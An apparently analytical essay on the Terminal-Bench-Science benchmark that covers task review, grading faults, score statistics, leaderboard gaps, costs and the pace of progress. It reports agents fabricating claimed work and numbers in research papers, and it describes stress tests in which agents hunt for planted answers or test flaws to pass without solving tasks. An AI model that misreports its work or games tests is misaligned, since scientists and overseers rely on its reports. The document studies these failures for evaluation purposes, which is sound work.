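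A reference solution doesn't prove that an agent could find the answer from the instructions. Whoever wrote the crack task knows where the crack is and could write a solution that just saves the right number. It would pass even if the measurements were too noisy for anyone to locate the crack. Bercovich therefore looks for solutions that investigate the problem before they solve it, as an agent would have to. In one submission about processing invoices, the solution corrected misspelled names using a particular measure of similarity. The author had invented the misspellings and knew this measure would catch them, but it would have failed on other, equally plausible misspellings.

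A reference solution that passes the tests does not prove that the science is right. If the task's author has misunderstood the physics, the solution and the tests will usually contain the same misunderstanding, so the solution will still pass.

### Agents that look for shortcuts

In the third trial run, the reviewers tell an agent to pass the tests any way it can except by solving the problem. The agent might search the task's files for the answer, such as an expert's label left in the lake data, or look for a flaw in the tests that lets an empty or fabricated result pass.

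An ordinary agent may never exploit a benchmark's weaknesses, but the benchmark has to hold up against agents that do. Otherwise a model could score higher because it is better at finding weaknesses, or more willing to use them, without being any better at science. Such weaknesses are common. Bercovich cites an audit of five public terminal benchmarks in which more than 15% of tasks had a working shortcut.

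If the agent finds a shortcut, the author can close it, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. A more capable model might find one a few months later, so the organisers would need to repeat the search as models improve.

### How grading goes wrong

The best evidence on grading errors comes from the general benchmark, which has been in use longer. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that led to the 28 repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0. People and language models had reviewed all 89 tasks and checked them for shortcuts before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports.

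The most common fault, in 16 of the 28 tasks, was a disagreement between the instructions and the tests. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight gave the agent or the tests too little time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault. Buchanan and colleagues reran the agents after the repairs, and the average pass rates show how different the effects were:

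| Task | Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Instructions and tests disagreed | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions and tests disagreed; too few resources | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests disagreed | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| rstan-to-pystan | Outside software or data changed | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Outside software or data changed | 53.3% | 36.7% |

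The tests for the first three tasks rejected valid work. Agents had often solved the tasks correctly, but in a way the author hadn't anticipated. Before the repair, sam-cell-seg looked like a task no model could do. This error is a particular risk in science, where there are often several respectable methods. It is safer to compare results with an independently known truth than with the output of the author's own method.

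The last task had the opposite problem. A broken environment left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted files they should have rejected. The pass rate fell when the team repaired the environment. A loose tolerance also lets wrong answers pass, but it is harder to notice because nothing breaks and nobody reports a pass as an error.

In other tasks, the instructions leave open a choice that the answer depends on. The melanoma task would have this fault if it didn't say whether patients with stable disease count as responders. Two agents could then measure every cell perfectly and report different results, and the tests would accept only the one that used the author's definition. The author can repair such a task by stating the choice in the instructions or by rewriting the tests to accept any defensible choice. Buchanan and colleagues usually preferred to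 change the tests, because extra instructions can give away part of the solution. Changing the tests works less well when the choice changes the scientific result, as it would here, so stating the definition seems better.

The author's answer can also be wrong. Buchanan and colleagues tried their audit on 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. The language models flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed defects in 12. The reviewers also found problems the models had missed, including a wrong reference answer in a task from Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark, and a question from Humanity's Last Exam with two plausible correct answers. Finding errors like these requires redoing the science, which is why so many of SciCode's defects took a specialist to find.

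Language models are useful for narrowing the search for faulty tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the automated audit flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the team eventually repaired, and 15 that the team left unchanged. These figures probably overstate the audit's accuracy, because it had helped the team decide which tasks to repair.

Many tasks still need fixing after release, even with more review beforehand. Terminal-Bench 3.0 went through nearly the same process as the science benchmark, including the runs with shortcut-seeking agents, but the team still fixed 19 of its 74 tasks for version 4.0. It removed eight tasks, including two that models refused to do and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

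About 31% of the tasks in version 2.0 and 26% of those in version 3.0 needed repair. At the same rates, 18 to 22 of the 70 science tasks would be faulty. This is a rough guess because the science tasks have different authors and need more specialist knowledge to check. Many of the faults would also make little difference to scores. In 18 of the 28 repaired tasks, the average pass rate changed by less than ten points, and the ranking of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested stayed much the same. The Terminal-Bench team plans to remove science tasks found to be underspecified from later releases.

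Tests that reject correct work matter more as scores rise, because they cause a larger share of the failures that look like missing ability. Suppose such tests make seven of the 70 tasks impossible to pass. Those tasks would account for one in seven failures by a model that scores 30%, but almost a third of the failures by a model that scores 68%, as GPT-6 Astra later did.

### Tests and rubrics

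The alternative to hidden tests is to have an expert or a language model grade the work against a rubric, deciding whether it meets each criterion. This makes it possible to assess research that has no single correct answer.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) used rubrics to grade whole research papers. Scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up their own work, with a list of conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

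Hidden tests like the ones in Terminal-Bench-Science would have missed most of those false claims because they don't check the agent's report. This is a serious omission for scientists who have to rely on the report. For example, an agent could pass by delivering a correct table of immune-cell distances, even if its report misdescribed how it got them.

Grading with rubrics is less consistent than grading with tests. Experts can disagree, as they did about the Greenland lakes, and their time is expensive, so rerunning a large comparison for every new model is hard. Language models are much cheaper but also disagree. When Buchanan and colleagues asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks were faulty, they gave the same verdict on only 69. The models were judging tasks rather than answers, and newer models were more consistent, but scores are hard to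 compare when they depend on the choice of judge.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows a language model to grade answers only in exceptional cases. According to Bercovich, a task's author has to show that the model grader almost never makes a mistake, for example because several different models always reach the same verdict. Such agreement is imperfect evidence, since models trained on much of the same text may share a misconception.

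Rubrics can also give credit for partly correct work. Under pass/fail grading, an agent that gets seven of the eight Raman values right gets the same result as one that delivers no file. Bercovich would like terminal tasks to award something like a letter grade, partly to show how quality improves as an agent spends more time. Tests can give partial credit without a judge by counting correct values or measuring each value's error. The task's author then has to decide how much each part is worth. In the crack task, a precise depth at the wrong end of the beam would probably deserve no credit.

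## What a score means and why one model gets several

The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science ranks models by resolution rate, the share of all trials that pass the hidden tests. Terminal-Bench ran three independent trials per task for each model, so with 70 tasks the calculation is:

resolution rate = passes / 210

Claude Opus 5, which led the first results with 30.0%, passed 63 trials. One more pass would have added about half a point.

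Dillmann's leaderboard prints an error beside each score, such as ±3.2 points for Opus 5. This is the standard error, which measures how far the score would typically move by chance if someone repeated the test. If each of n trials passes independently with probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Opus 5, p is 0.3 and n is 210, which gives √(0.3 × 0.7 / 210), or 3.2 points. The formula also reproduces the errors printed for GPT-6 Astra (68.1% ± 3.2) and GPT-5.6 Luna (3.3% ± 1.2), so the leaderboard almost certainly uses it. The range within two standard errors of Opus 5's score is about 24% to 36%.

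### Why the printed error can be too small or too large

The formula treats the 210 trials as independent, but trials on the same task tend to have the same result. For example, an agent that overlooks the changing dust pattern in the cosmology task will probably overlook it again.

Suppose the 70 tasks are a sample of a much larger body of scientific work, and a model either always or never solves a given task. The second and third trials then add no information, and the error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 70), or 5.5 points. For someone who cares only about these 70 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error, and the total is at most 3.2 points. It reaches that maximum only if every task has the same 30% chance of a pass, and it falls to zero if repeated trials always agree.

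The real situation is somewhere in between. Let ρ be the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from luck within a task. With k trials on each of m tasks, the error for the larger body of work is:

√(p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (km))

With three trials on 70 tasks and p = 0.3, this gives 3.2 points when ρ is 0 and 5.5 when ρ is 1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 provides enough data to estimate ρ. It reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for three models, each run 10 to 12 times per task. If the trials were independent, the errors would be 1.6 to 1.9 points. If the smallest error belongs to the lowest score and the largest to the highest, ρ is about 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.5, the standard error of Opus 5's leaderboard score is about 4.5 points when the score is used to estimate performance on scientific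 work in general, and about 2.2 points when it is used to estimate performance on the 70 tasks alone.

Even the larger figure assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which they aren't, because reviewers selected them for difficulty.

Anthropic also notes that the errors on this benchmark are about twice those on Terminal-Bench 4.0, despite similar numbers of trials, and attributes the uncertainty mainly to the tasks. But the errors it reports for Terminal-Bench 4.0, 1.6 to 2 points, are almost exactly what the formula for independent trials gives, so at least part of the difference may come from calculating the errors differently.

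Running more trials would reduce the error only a little. With ρ at 0.5, going from three trials per task to ten would reduce the error on a 30% score from 4.5 to 4.1 points and more than triple the cost. Doubling the number of tasks and keeping three trials for each would reduce it to 3.2 points.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than single scores because all the models face the same tasks, so some of the luck cancels out. Even so, many leaderboard positions are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Claude Fable 5 by only two passes out of 210. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.8 points, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the printed errors, is 4.6 points. The 38-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 is far too large to be explained by luck.

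### Scores for single fields

The leaderboard also gives scores for each of the five areas, and these depend on far fewer trials:

| Area | Tasks | Trials | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 57 | 59.6% | 38.6% | 29.8% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 51 | 58.8% | 37.3% | 27.5% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 24 | 79.2% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 51 | 80.4% | 41.2% | 25.5% |
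| Engineering sciences | 9 | 27 | 70.4% | 48.1% | 29.6% |
| All | 70 | 210 | 68.1% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

In the Earth sciences, one task can change a score by 12.5 points. Opus 5 seems better than Fable 5.1 there, though it is worse in every other area, but it leads by only 11 passes to 9. The reported error on Opus 5's score is 10.2 points, and it would be 17.6 if repeated trials always gave the same result. With so few tasks, the data can show that Astra (19 passes) is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol (5 passes), but can't rank models with similar scores.

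Three models score 0% in the Earth sciences, with no error value shown. The formula gives an error of zero when a model passes no trials. This is misleading, because a model with a 10% chance of passing each trial would still fail all 24 about 8% of the time, even if the trials were independent.

### Solving some tasks always or many tasks sometimes

Very different agents can score 30%. Opus 5's 63 passes could come from 21 tasks solved three times each, with the other 49 never solved, or from 63 tasks solved once each. In the first case, a scientist could rely on the agent for certain jobs but not for the rest. In the second, the agent could produce a correct result for almost any job if it had three attempts, but somebody would have to work out which one was correct.

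The leaderboard doesn't break its results down by task, but Anthropic reports that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. That pattern is closer to the first kind of agent. Another attempt helps most on the 23 or so tasks in between. Three independent attempts give an agent an 87.5% chance of at least one success on a task it passes half the time, but only a 14% chance on a task it passes 5% of the time.

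The resolution rate is an average over single attempts, so it estimates how often one attempt succeeds. Benchmark teams sometimes report the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in several attempts, which is higher.

### One model, two scores

Several models have one score from their developer and another from the leaderboard:

| Model | Developer | Leaderboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
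| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 40.0% | +12.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% | −1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | 68.1% | −3.5 |

Of these four differences, only the 12.6-point one for Fable 5.1 is too large to attribute to chance. Both runs used the same 70 tasks, so the choice of tasks can't have caused it. Random variation between trials gives a standard error of at most 3.4 points for the leaderboard's 210 trials and 1.9 for Anthropic's 700, or 3.9 for the difference between them. The gap is more than three times that, and chance alone would produce one so large about once in a thousand comparisons.

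Fable 5.1 scored 27.9 points higher than Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, but 18.6 points higher on the leaderboard. OpenAI's comparison table mixes the two sources, listing Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 (52.6%) and the leaderboard's for Fable 5 (21.4%). Subtracting one from the other gives 31.2 points, a larger improvement than either source shows.

The table doesn't show a consistent bias in developers' favour, though they could have a reason to choose favourable conditions. OpenAI's figure for its own model is lower than the leaderboard's, even though OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, while the leaderboard's Astra score comes from a run in Codex. OpenAI warns that its results may differ slightly from those of the product.

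### Harness, effort and time limits

Both runs of Fable 5.1 used Claude Code as the harness. Anthropic turned on an option called --bare, while the leaderboard's entry doesn't list any options. The option probably doesn't add 12 points to every model's score, because Anthropic's scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 aren't well above the leaderboard's. They aren't on Terminal-Bench 4.0 either, where Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. The option could still affect only Fable 5.1.

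Switching to a different harness can move a score by several points. Terminal-Bench's measurements on version 2.1 put Claude Opus 4.7 at 69.7% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus 2, each with an error of 2.7 points. The science leaderboard doesn't use the same harness for every model. Anthropic's models run in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, and Google's in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness. DeepSeek's models also run in Codex, which OpenAI designed for its own models.

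The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Both Fable 5.1 runs used the maximum, so effort can't explain the gap between their scores. Anthropic's announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, lists high as the default in Claude Code, so both scores were measured above the setting users get by default. At low or medium effort, Fable 5.1 performs about as well as Fable 5 or better, at a much lower cost.

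A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a score. On FrontierCode, a test based on changes to open-source software, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher settings, the model kept getting better at the task but more often made small, unrequested changes, which the graders counted as failures. Terminal-Bench-Science mostly checks the listed files, so unrequested changes are less likely to lower scores there.

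Time limits and computing resources could matter more. Anthropic describes the versions of Terminal-Bench before 4.0 as very sensitive to both, and says that even in 4.0, which company supplies the isolated computers may affect a few tasks. Anthropic doesn't state the time limits or hardware for its science runs, and the leaderboard doesn't list them either, so readers can't tell from these documents whether time limits or hardware caused the gap.

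### Safeguards that change the model

Fable 5.1 has safeguards that check for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and a different model can take over when they flag one. Anthropic kept the safeguards on during its tests, so Opus 5 completed the flagged biology tasks and Opus 4.8 the flagged cybersecurity tasks, which Anthropic says probably lowered the results. If the safeguards intervened in any of the science tasks, the 52.6% is partly a score for other models. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened.

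Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, so comparing the two shows how much the stricter safeguards lower the score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't report a separate Mythos score for the science benchmark.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count a task that another model finished. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with help from substitute models and 79.03% when every attempt with such help counted as a failure. Substitute models helped on 23 of the 267 attempts, and the two scores imply that 16 of those 23 passed.

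In a subject with strict safeguards, the way refusals are scored can affect the result more than the model's ability. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on Vals AI's run of GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

The harness also affects how often the safeguards intervene. On SpatialBench-Verified, a test from the biological data software company LatchBio, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. On most tests, Opus 5 instead refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. Fable 5.1 never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, so a biological subject alone doesn't cause a refusal.

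If the leaderboard run counted refusals as failures and Anthropic's run didn't, that would explain some of the gap, but biology alone can't plausibly explain all of it. Fable 5.1 would need about 26 more passes on the leaderboard to match Anthropic's figure. If they all came from the life sciences, it would go from passing 22 of its 57 life sciences trials to passing about 48, or roughly 85%. Astra, which is well ahead overall, passed 59.6% of its life sciences trials. Leaving out the life sciences raises Fable 5.1's leaderboard score only from 40.0% to 40.5%.

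Fable 5.1's score is also fairly low in all five areas, between 37.3% and 48.1%. The safeguards could have flagged some tasks outside the life sciences, such as a chemistry task about the shapes of molecules, but neither source reports this. Since neither explains the rest of the gap, it is safest to treat Fable 5.1's score as between 40% and 53%. Fable 5.1 ranks below Astra either way, because Astra's lower score, 64.6%, is well above Fable 5.1's higher one.

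### The cost of a run

Models charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of a word. An agent uses a lot of them because the model has to take in the earlier commands and results again at each step. Dillmann's leaderboard gives the total tokens and cost for each model. Dividing the cost by the number of passes gives a rough price for a successful result:

| Model | Resolution rate | Tokens (billions) | Cost of full run | Cost per pass |
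|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 2.3 | $4,997 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 8.7 | $4,874 | $37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 3.8 | $6,250 | $74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 7.3 | $6,990 | $111 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 8.4 | $4,220 | $90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 6.4 | $14,180 | $315 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.7% | 14.9 | $386 | $12 |

Fable 5 was the most expensive run in this table and had one of the lower scores. It cost nearly three times as much as Astra and passed less than a third as many trials. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used more than six times as many tokens as Astra but cost about a thirteenth as much, because its tokens are much cheaper.

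DeepSeek clearly has the lowest cost per pass, but this overstates its value to a scientist. It fails more than five times for every pass, and a scientist doing new work has no hidden tests to identify the correct result. Checking six analyses of melanoma images could easily cost more than the $23 saved. Running it repeatedly also wouldn't help much with tasks it almost never solves.

Prices can change without any change in ability. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the price of rereading text the model has already processed to $0.25 per million tokens, a 75% reduction. On the science leaderboard, Fable 5.1 used about 41% fewer tokens than Fable 5, and the average price per token was about a quarter lower.

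*Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports that on Artificial Analysis's own collection of tests, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task, even after the price cut. The science benchmark leaderboard's token totals also include text the model reads, so the token counts aren't directly comparable, but the cost rose on Artificial Analysis's tests and fell on the science benchmark. The unusually cheap run on the science benchmark also has the unexplained low score. A record of how each trial ended would show whether some stopped early.

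### Artificial Analysis's own runs

Artificial Analysis, the company behind one of the GPQA Diamond leaderboards, now runs Terminal-Bench-Science itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a method close to that of the benchmark's own leaderboard, with 70 tasks, three attempts at each, and tests that determine whether each attempt passes. Because the number of tasks and attempts is the same, its scores have the same statistical uncertainty as the leaderboard's.

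A model's scores may come from different harnesses. Artificial Analysis uses mini-SWE-agent for every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to an announcement archived by the newsletter The Code. Using one harness makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, while running each model in its developer's own harness is closer to what customers use. The method page doesn't name the harness for the science benchmark, so combining that benchmark's scores with the leaderboard's would be unwise.

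The science benchmark makes up 15% of version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Science accounts for 25% of the index, and the other 10% comes from CritPt, a set of hard physics problems. No other test with public tasks has as much weight as the science benchmark.

At that weight, a ten-point rise on Terminal-Bench-Science adds 1.5 points to the index. The disagreement over Fable 5.1 would shift the index by 1.9 points. In OpenAI's comparison, which used an earlier version of the index, six recent models were within seven points of one another, so an unexplained difference on this one benchmark could change their order.

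## How fast scores have risen and how much of the rise is ability

The best score on Terminal-Bench-Science more than doubled within weeks of the first release in August 2026. Dillmann's leaderboard gives a release date for every model, so the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI can be put in order:

| Released in 2026 | Model | Resolution rate | Passes out of 210 | Odds of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
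| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 22 | 0.12 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 45 | 0.27 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 47 | 0.29 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 63 | 0.43 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 84 | 0.67 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 143 | 2.13 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 133 | 1.73 |

The odds are passes divided by failures. The dates are model release dates, not test dates. Terminal-Bench published the first four scores together in August. Opus 4.8 is the oldest model on the leaderboard, so there is no record of how long scores had been low before May.

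Other developers' models score much lower but have improved too. Google's Gemini Flash went from 5.7% to 12.4% between versions released 20 days apart, and xAI's Grok went from 7.1% to 14.3% in 40 days. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from 13 August, scores 3.8%, and its V4.1 Flash, from 10 September, scores 15.7%.

The leaderboard lists nothing newer than Opus 5.5, so in early December 2026 the best listed score belonged to a three-month-old model. It omits Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's Gemini 4 is also missing, although it appears on several of Snorkel AI's other leaderboards.

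These models may well have pushed the best score higher, but it's hard to guess how far. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this mainly on a single task, a race to train a small language model on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. Fable 5.1 is also well below the current record on the science benchmark. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is less clear. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 gained very little over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and a lot on others.

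### Points and odds

The score rose by 57.6 percentage points in the 98 days from Opus 4.8 to GPT-6 Astra. The odds of a pass rose about 18-fold, from 22 passes and 188 failures to 143 passes and 67 failures. Because there were so few passes at the start, chance variation in the trials alone means the increase could be anywhere from roughly 11-fold to 31-fold.

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress when scores are near 0% or 100%. Suppose a new model has four times its predecessor's odds of passing each task. Its pass rate would rise from 5% to 17% on one task (12 points), from 50% to 80% on another (30 points), and from 90% to 97% on a third (7 points). Scores therefore tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, even if the models improve at a constant pace.

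Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 19.5 points higher. Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after that and gained another 33.3 points. Progress seems to have sped up a great deal when measured in points, but it looks steady when measured in odds, which rose 3.7-fold in the first step and 4.0-fold in the second.

The choice of measure can also change which test seems to have improved most. The Next Web (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several tests, including FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems:

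| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 2.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 8.3 |

FrontierMath has the smallest gain in points and the largest in odds. But odds are less reliable near 100%, where they depend on a handful of failures. If Astra had scored 95% on FrontierMath instead of 97.6%, the last figure in the table would be 3.9.

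Odds are also misleading if some failures have nothing to do with ability. In Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Astra scored 87.27% and Sol 85.77%, so Astra's odds were only 14% higher. On the science leaderboard, Astra's odds are more than seven times Sol's. Astra may be only slightly better at the older tasks, or most of the remaining failures may come from time limits or faulty tests, which no model can overcome. Failures of this kind would also make the rise on the science benchmark look too small. If a tenth of the science tasks were impossible to pass, the odds on the others would have risen about 24-fold rather than 18-fold.

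The 18-fold figure also depends on which model the count starts from. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored twice as high. From Fable 5 to Astra, the odds rose about eightfold in 86 days. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the odds for all seven models implies that the odds doubled about every 32 days. This summarizes the rise better than comparing the lowest model with the highest, but seven models over four months are too few to predict much.

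### Gains in each field

Astra's scores vary by more than 20 points between fields:

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical sciences | 31.4% | 80.4% | 49 | 9 |
| Earth sciences | 20.8% | 79.2% | 58 | 14 |
| Engineering sciences | 14.8% | 70.4% | 56 | 14 |
| Life sciences | 17.5% | 59.6% | 42 | 7 |
| Physical sciences | 23.5% | 58.8% | 35 | 5 |

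The two 14s come from areas with only 24 and 27 trials, so they are very rough. But Anthropic's models also improved least in the physical sciences, where the odds of passing rose less than sixfold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, compared with about 16-fold or more in every other area. Opus 4.8 had passed 11 trials in the physical sciences and 11 in the other four areas combined. Perhaps the physical sciences had a few tasks that older models could already do, along with others that remain hard. The leaderboard doesn't give results for individual tasks, so there's no way to check.

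The 21.6-point gap between Astra's best and worst areas could also be partly luck. Its standard error is 8.9 points if all the trials are independent, or around 12.6 if trials on the same task agree as often as Anthropic's data suggest.

Mathematics doesn't account for the overall rise. Without those 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scores 11.3% and Astra 64.2%, a 14-fold increase in the odds.

### Other measures of pace

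METR usually measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

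Comparing METR's trend with the science scores requires an assumption about how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of completing it. METR's trend would then lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.9 in 98 days and raise the odds on a fixed set of tasks by the same factor. The odds on the science tasks rose 18-fold over the same period.

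A steeper fall in the odds of success as tasks get longer wouldn't plausibly close the gap. For METR's trend to produce an 18-fold rise, each doubling in task length would have to cut those odds about 26-fold. An agent with an even chance on ten-hour tasks would then complete 96% of five-hour tasks but 4% of twenty-hour tasks. So either agents improved much faster at this kind of science than at METR's tasks, or something besides ability raised the science scores. Part of the difference may come from timing, since METR's trend covers a longer period and the 98 days end with an unusually strong model.

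The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The two models came out 67 days apart, so the best score rose about twice as fast between them as it had in the earlier trend.

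A one-point rise in the index doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success on science tasks, so the two rises can't be compared directly. Still, the index suggests progress in late 2026 was faster than usual across many kinds of test. A doubling of the pace is a much smaller change than the science scores would suggest, but a sudden jump on one benchmark will always look smaller in an average of many.

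### Tasks chosen because two models failed them

The reviewers calibrated the tasks against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models they had. Terminal-Bench rejected tasks that frontier systems could already solve easily, so it has fewer of the tasks these two models are good at than an unfiltered collection would. Models released later don't have this disadvantage.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Two equally able models, A and B, each solve 200 of 400 proposed tasks, but not the same 200. The reviewers test only model A and reject three-quarters of the tasks it solves:

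| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | Total | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed tasks | 120 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| Accepted tasks | 30 | 20 | 80 | 120 | 250 | 20% | 44% |

If B comes out a month after A, AI will seem to have made rapid progress, although B is no better than A. If the two models solved exactly the same tasks, the filter would reduce both scores to 20% and the gap would disappear. An older model's handicap should therefore be larger against another company's model, which probably fails in different ways, than against its own successor.

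In the example, B's odds are about three times A's. On the real benchmark, Astra's odds are five times Opus 5's. If the benchmark's filter were as strong as the one in the example, the real improvement in odds would be only about 1.6-fold.

The actual filter was probably weaker. Because it handicapped Opus 5, it should have made the step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 look too small and the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 look too large. But the two steps were similar, with the odds rising 3.7-fold and then 4.0-fold. If the real improvement was the same each time, filtering lowered Opus 5's odds by only about 5%.

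This estimate is rough. Because of luck in the trials, the true effect could be larger, up to a factor of about 1.6. In that case Opus 5 would have scored around 40% without the filter, and Astra's odds would still be about three times as high. The filter probably also lowered Opus 4.8's score, because the two models are likely to fail on many of the same tasks. That would also make the true effect larger than the estimate. There is also no strong reason to think that both steps were equally large.

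Terminal-Bench doesn't list Claude Fable 5 among its calibration models, so Fable 5's scores provide another check on the effect of filtering. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the general benchmark, Dillmann's page lists 42.7% for Opus 5, 34.6% for Sol and 34.1% for Fable 5. Their science scores are lower by 12.7, 12.2 and 12.7 points respectively. If filtering had hurt only the two models used for it, Fable 5's drop should have been smaller. Filtering seems more likely to have lowered the whole generation's scores by a similar amount, which would still make later models look better in comparison.

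Among models that had no part in the calibration, the odds rose 2.3-fold between the two Gemini Flash models, 2.2-fold between the two Grok models and 4.7-fold between the two DeepSeek models. Filtering against Opus 5 and Sol gives no obvious advantage to the newer model in any of these pairs.

Some of the handicap may also have disappeared when Terminal-Bench ran the official trials. A model that passes a task half the time may fail it by chance during review, making the task look harder than it is. If the leaderboard's three trials were new, the model would still pass about half the time, and only consistent weaknesses would carry over into the score.

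### Public tasks in the training data

A model can also score higher because it saw the tasks during training, which researchers call contamination. The benchmark's tests and reference solutions are public too, so a model that had learned them might know where the crack is without analysing any measurements. A long program is harder to memorise than a number, but even a vague memory of which method works would help.

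The dates make this unlikely for Fable 5.1. Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data largely ends, as June 2026, two months before the first release. But the contributors worked in a public repository, so some tasks may have been online by June. The last stages of training could also have included material from after the cutoff.

Astra and Opus 5.5 came out after the benchmark, so contamination is more plausible for them. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 also came out in September, and none of them scores above 16%. If a few weeks of public exposure were enough to reach 60%, it would probably have helped more than two of the models released that month. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the three lower-scoring models may be smaller, or their developers may have excluded the tasks from training.

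New tasks provide a better test. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure might have affected results on existing benchmarks, so it built new tests, including a version of ExploitBench covering June to August 2026. OpenAI's scores on the two versions are very different:

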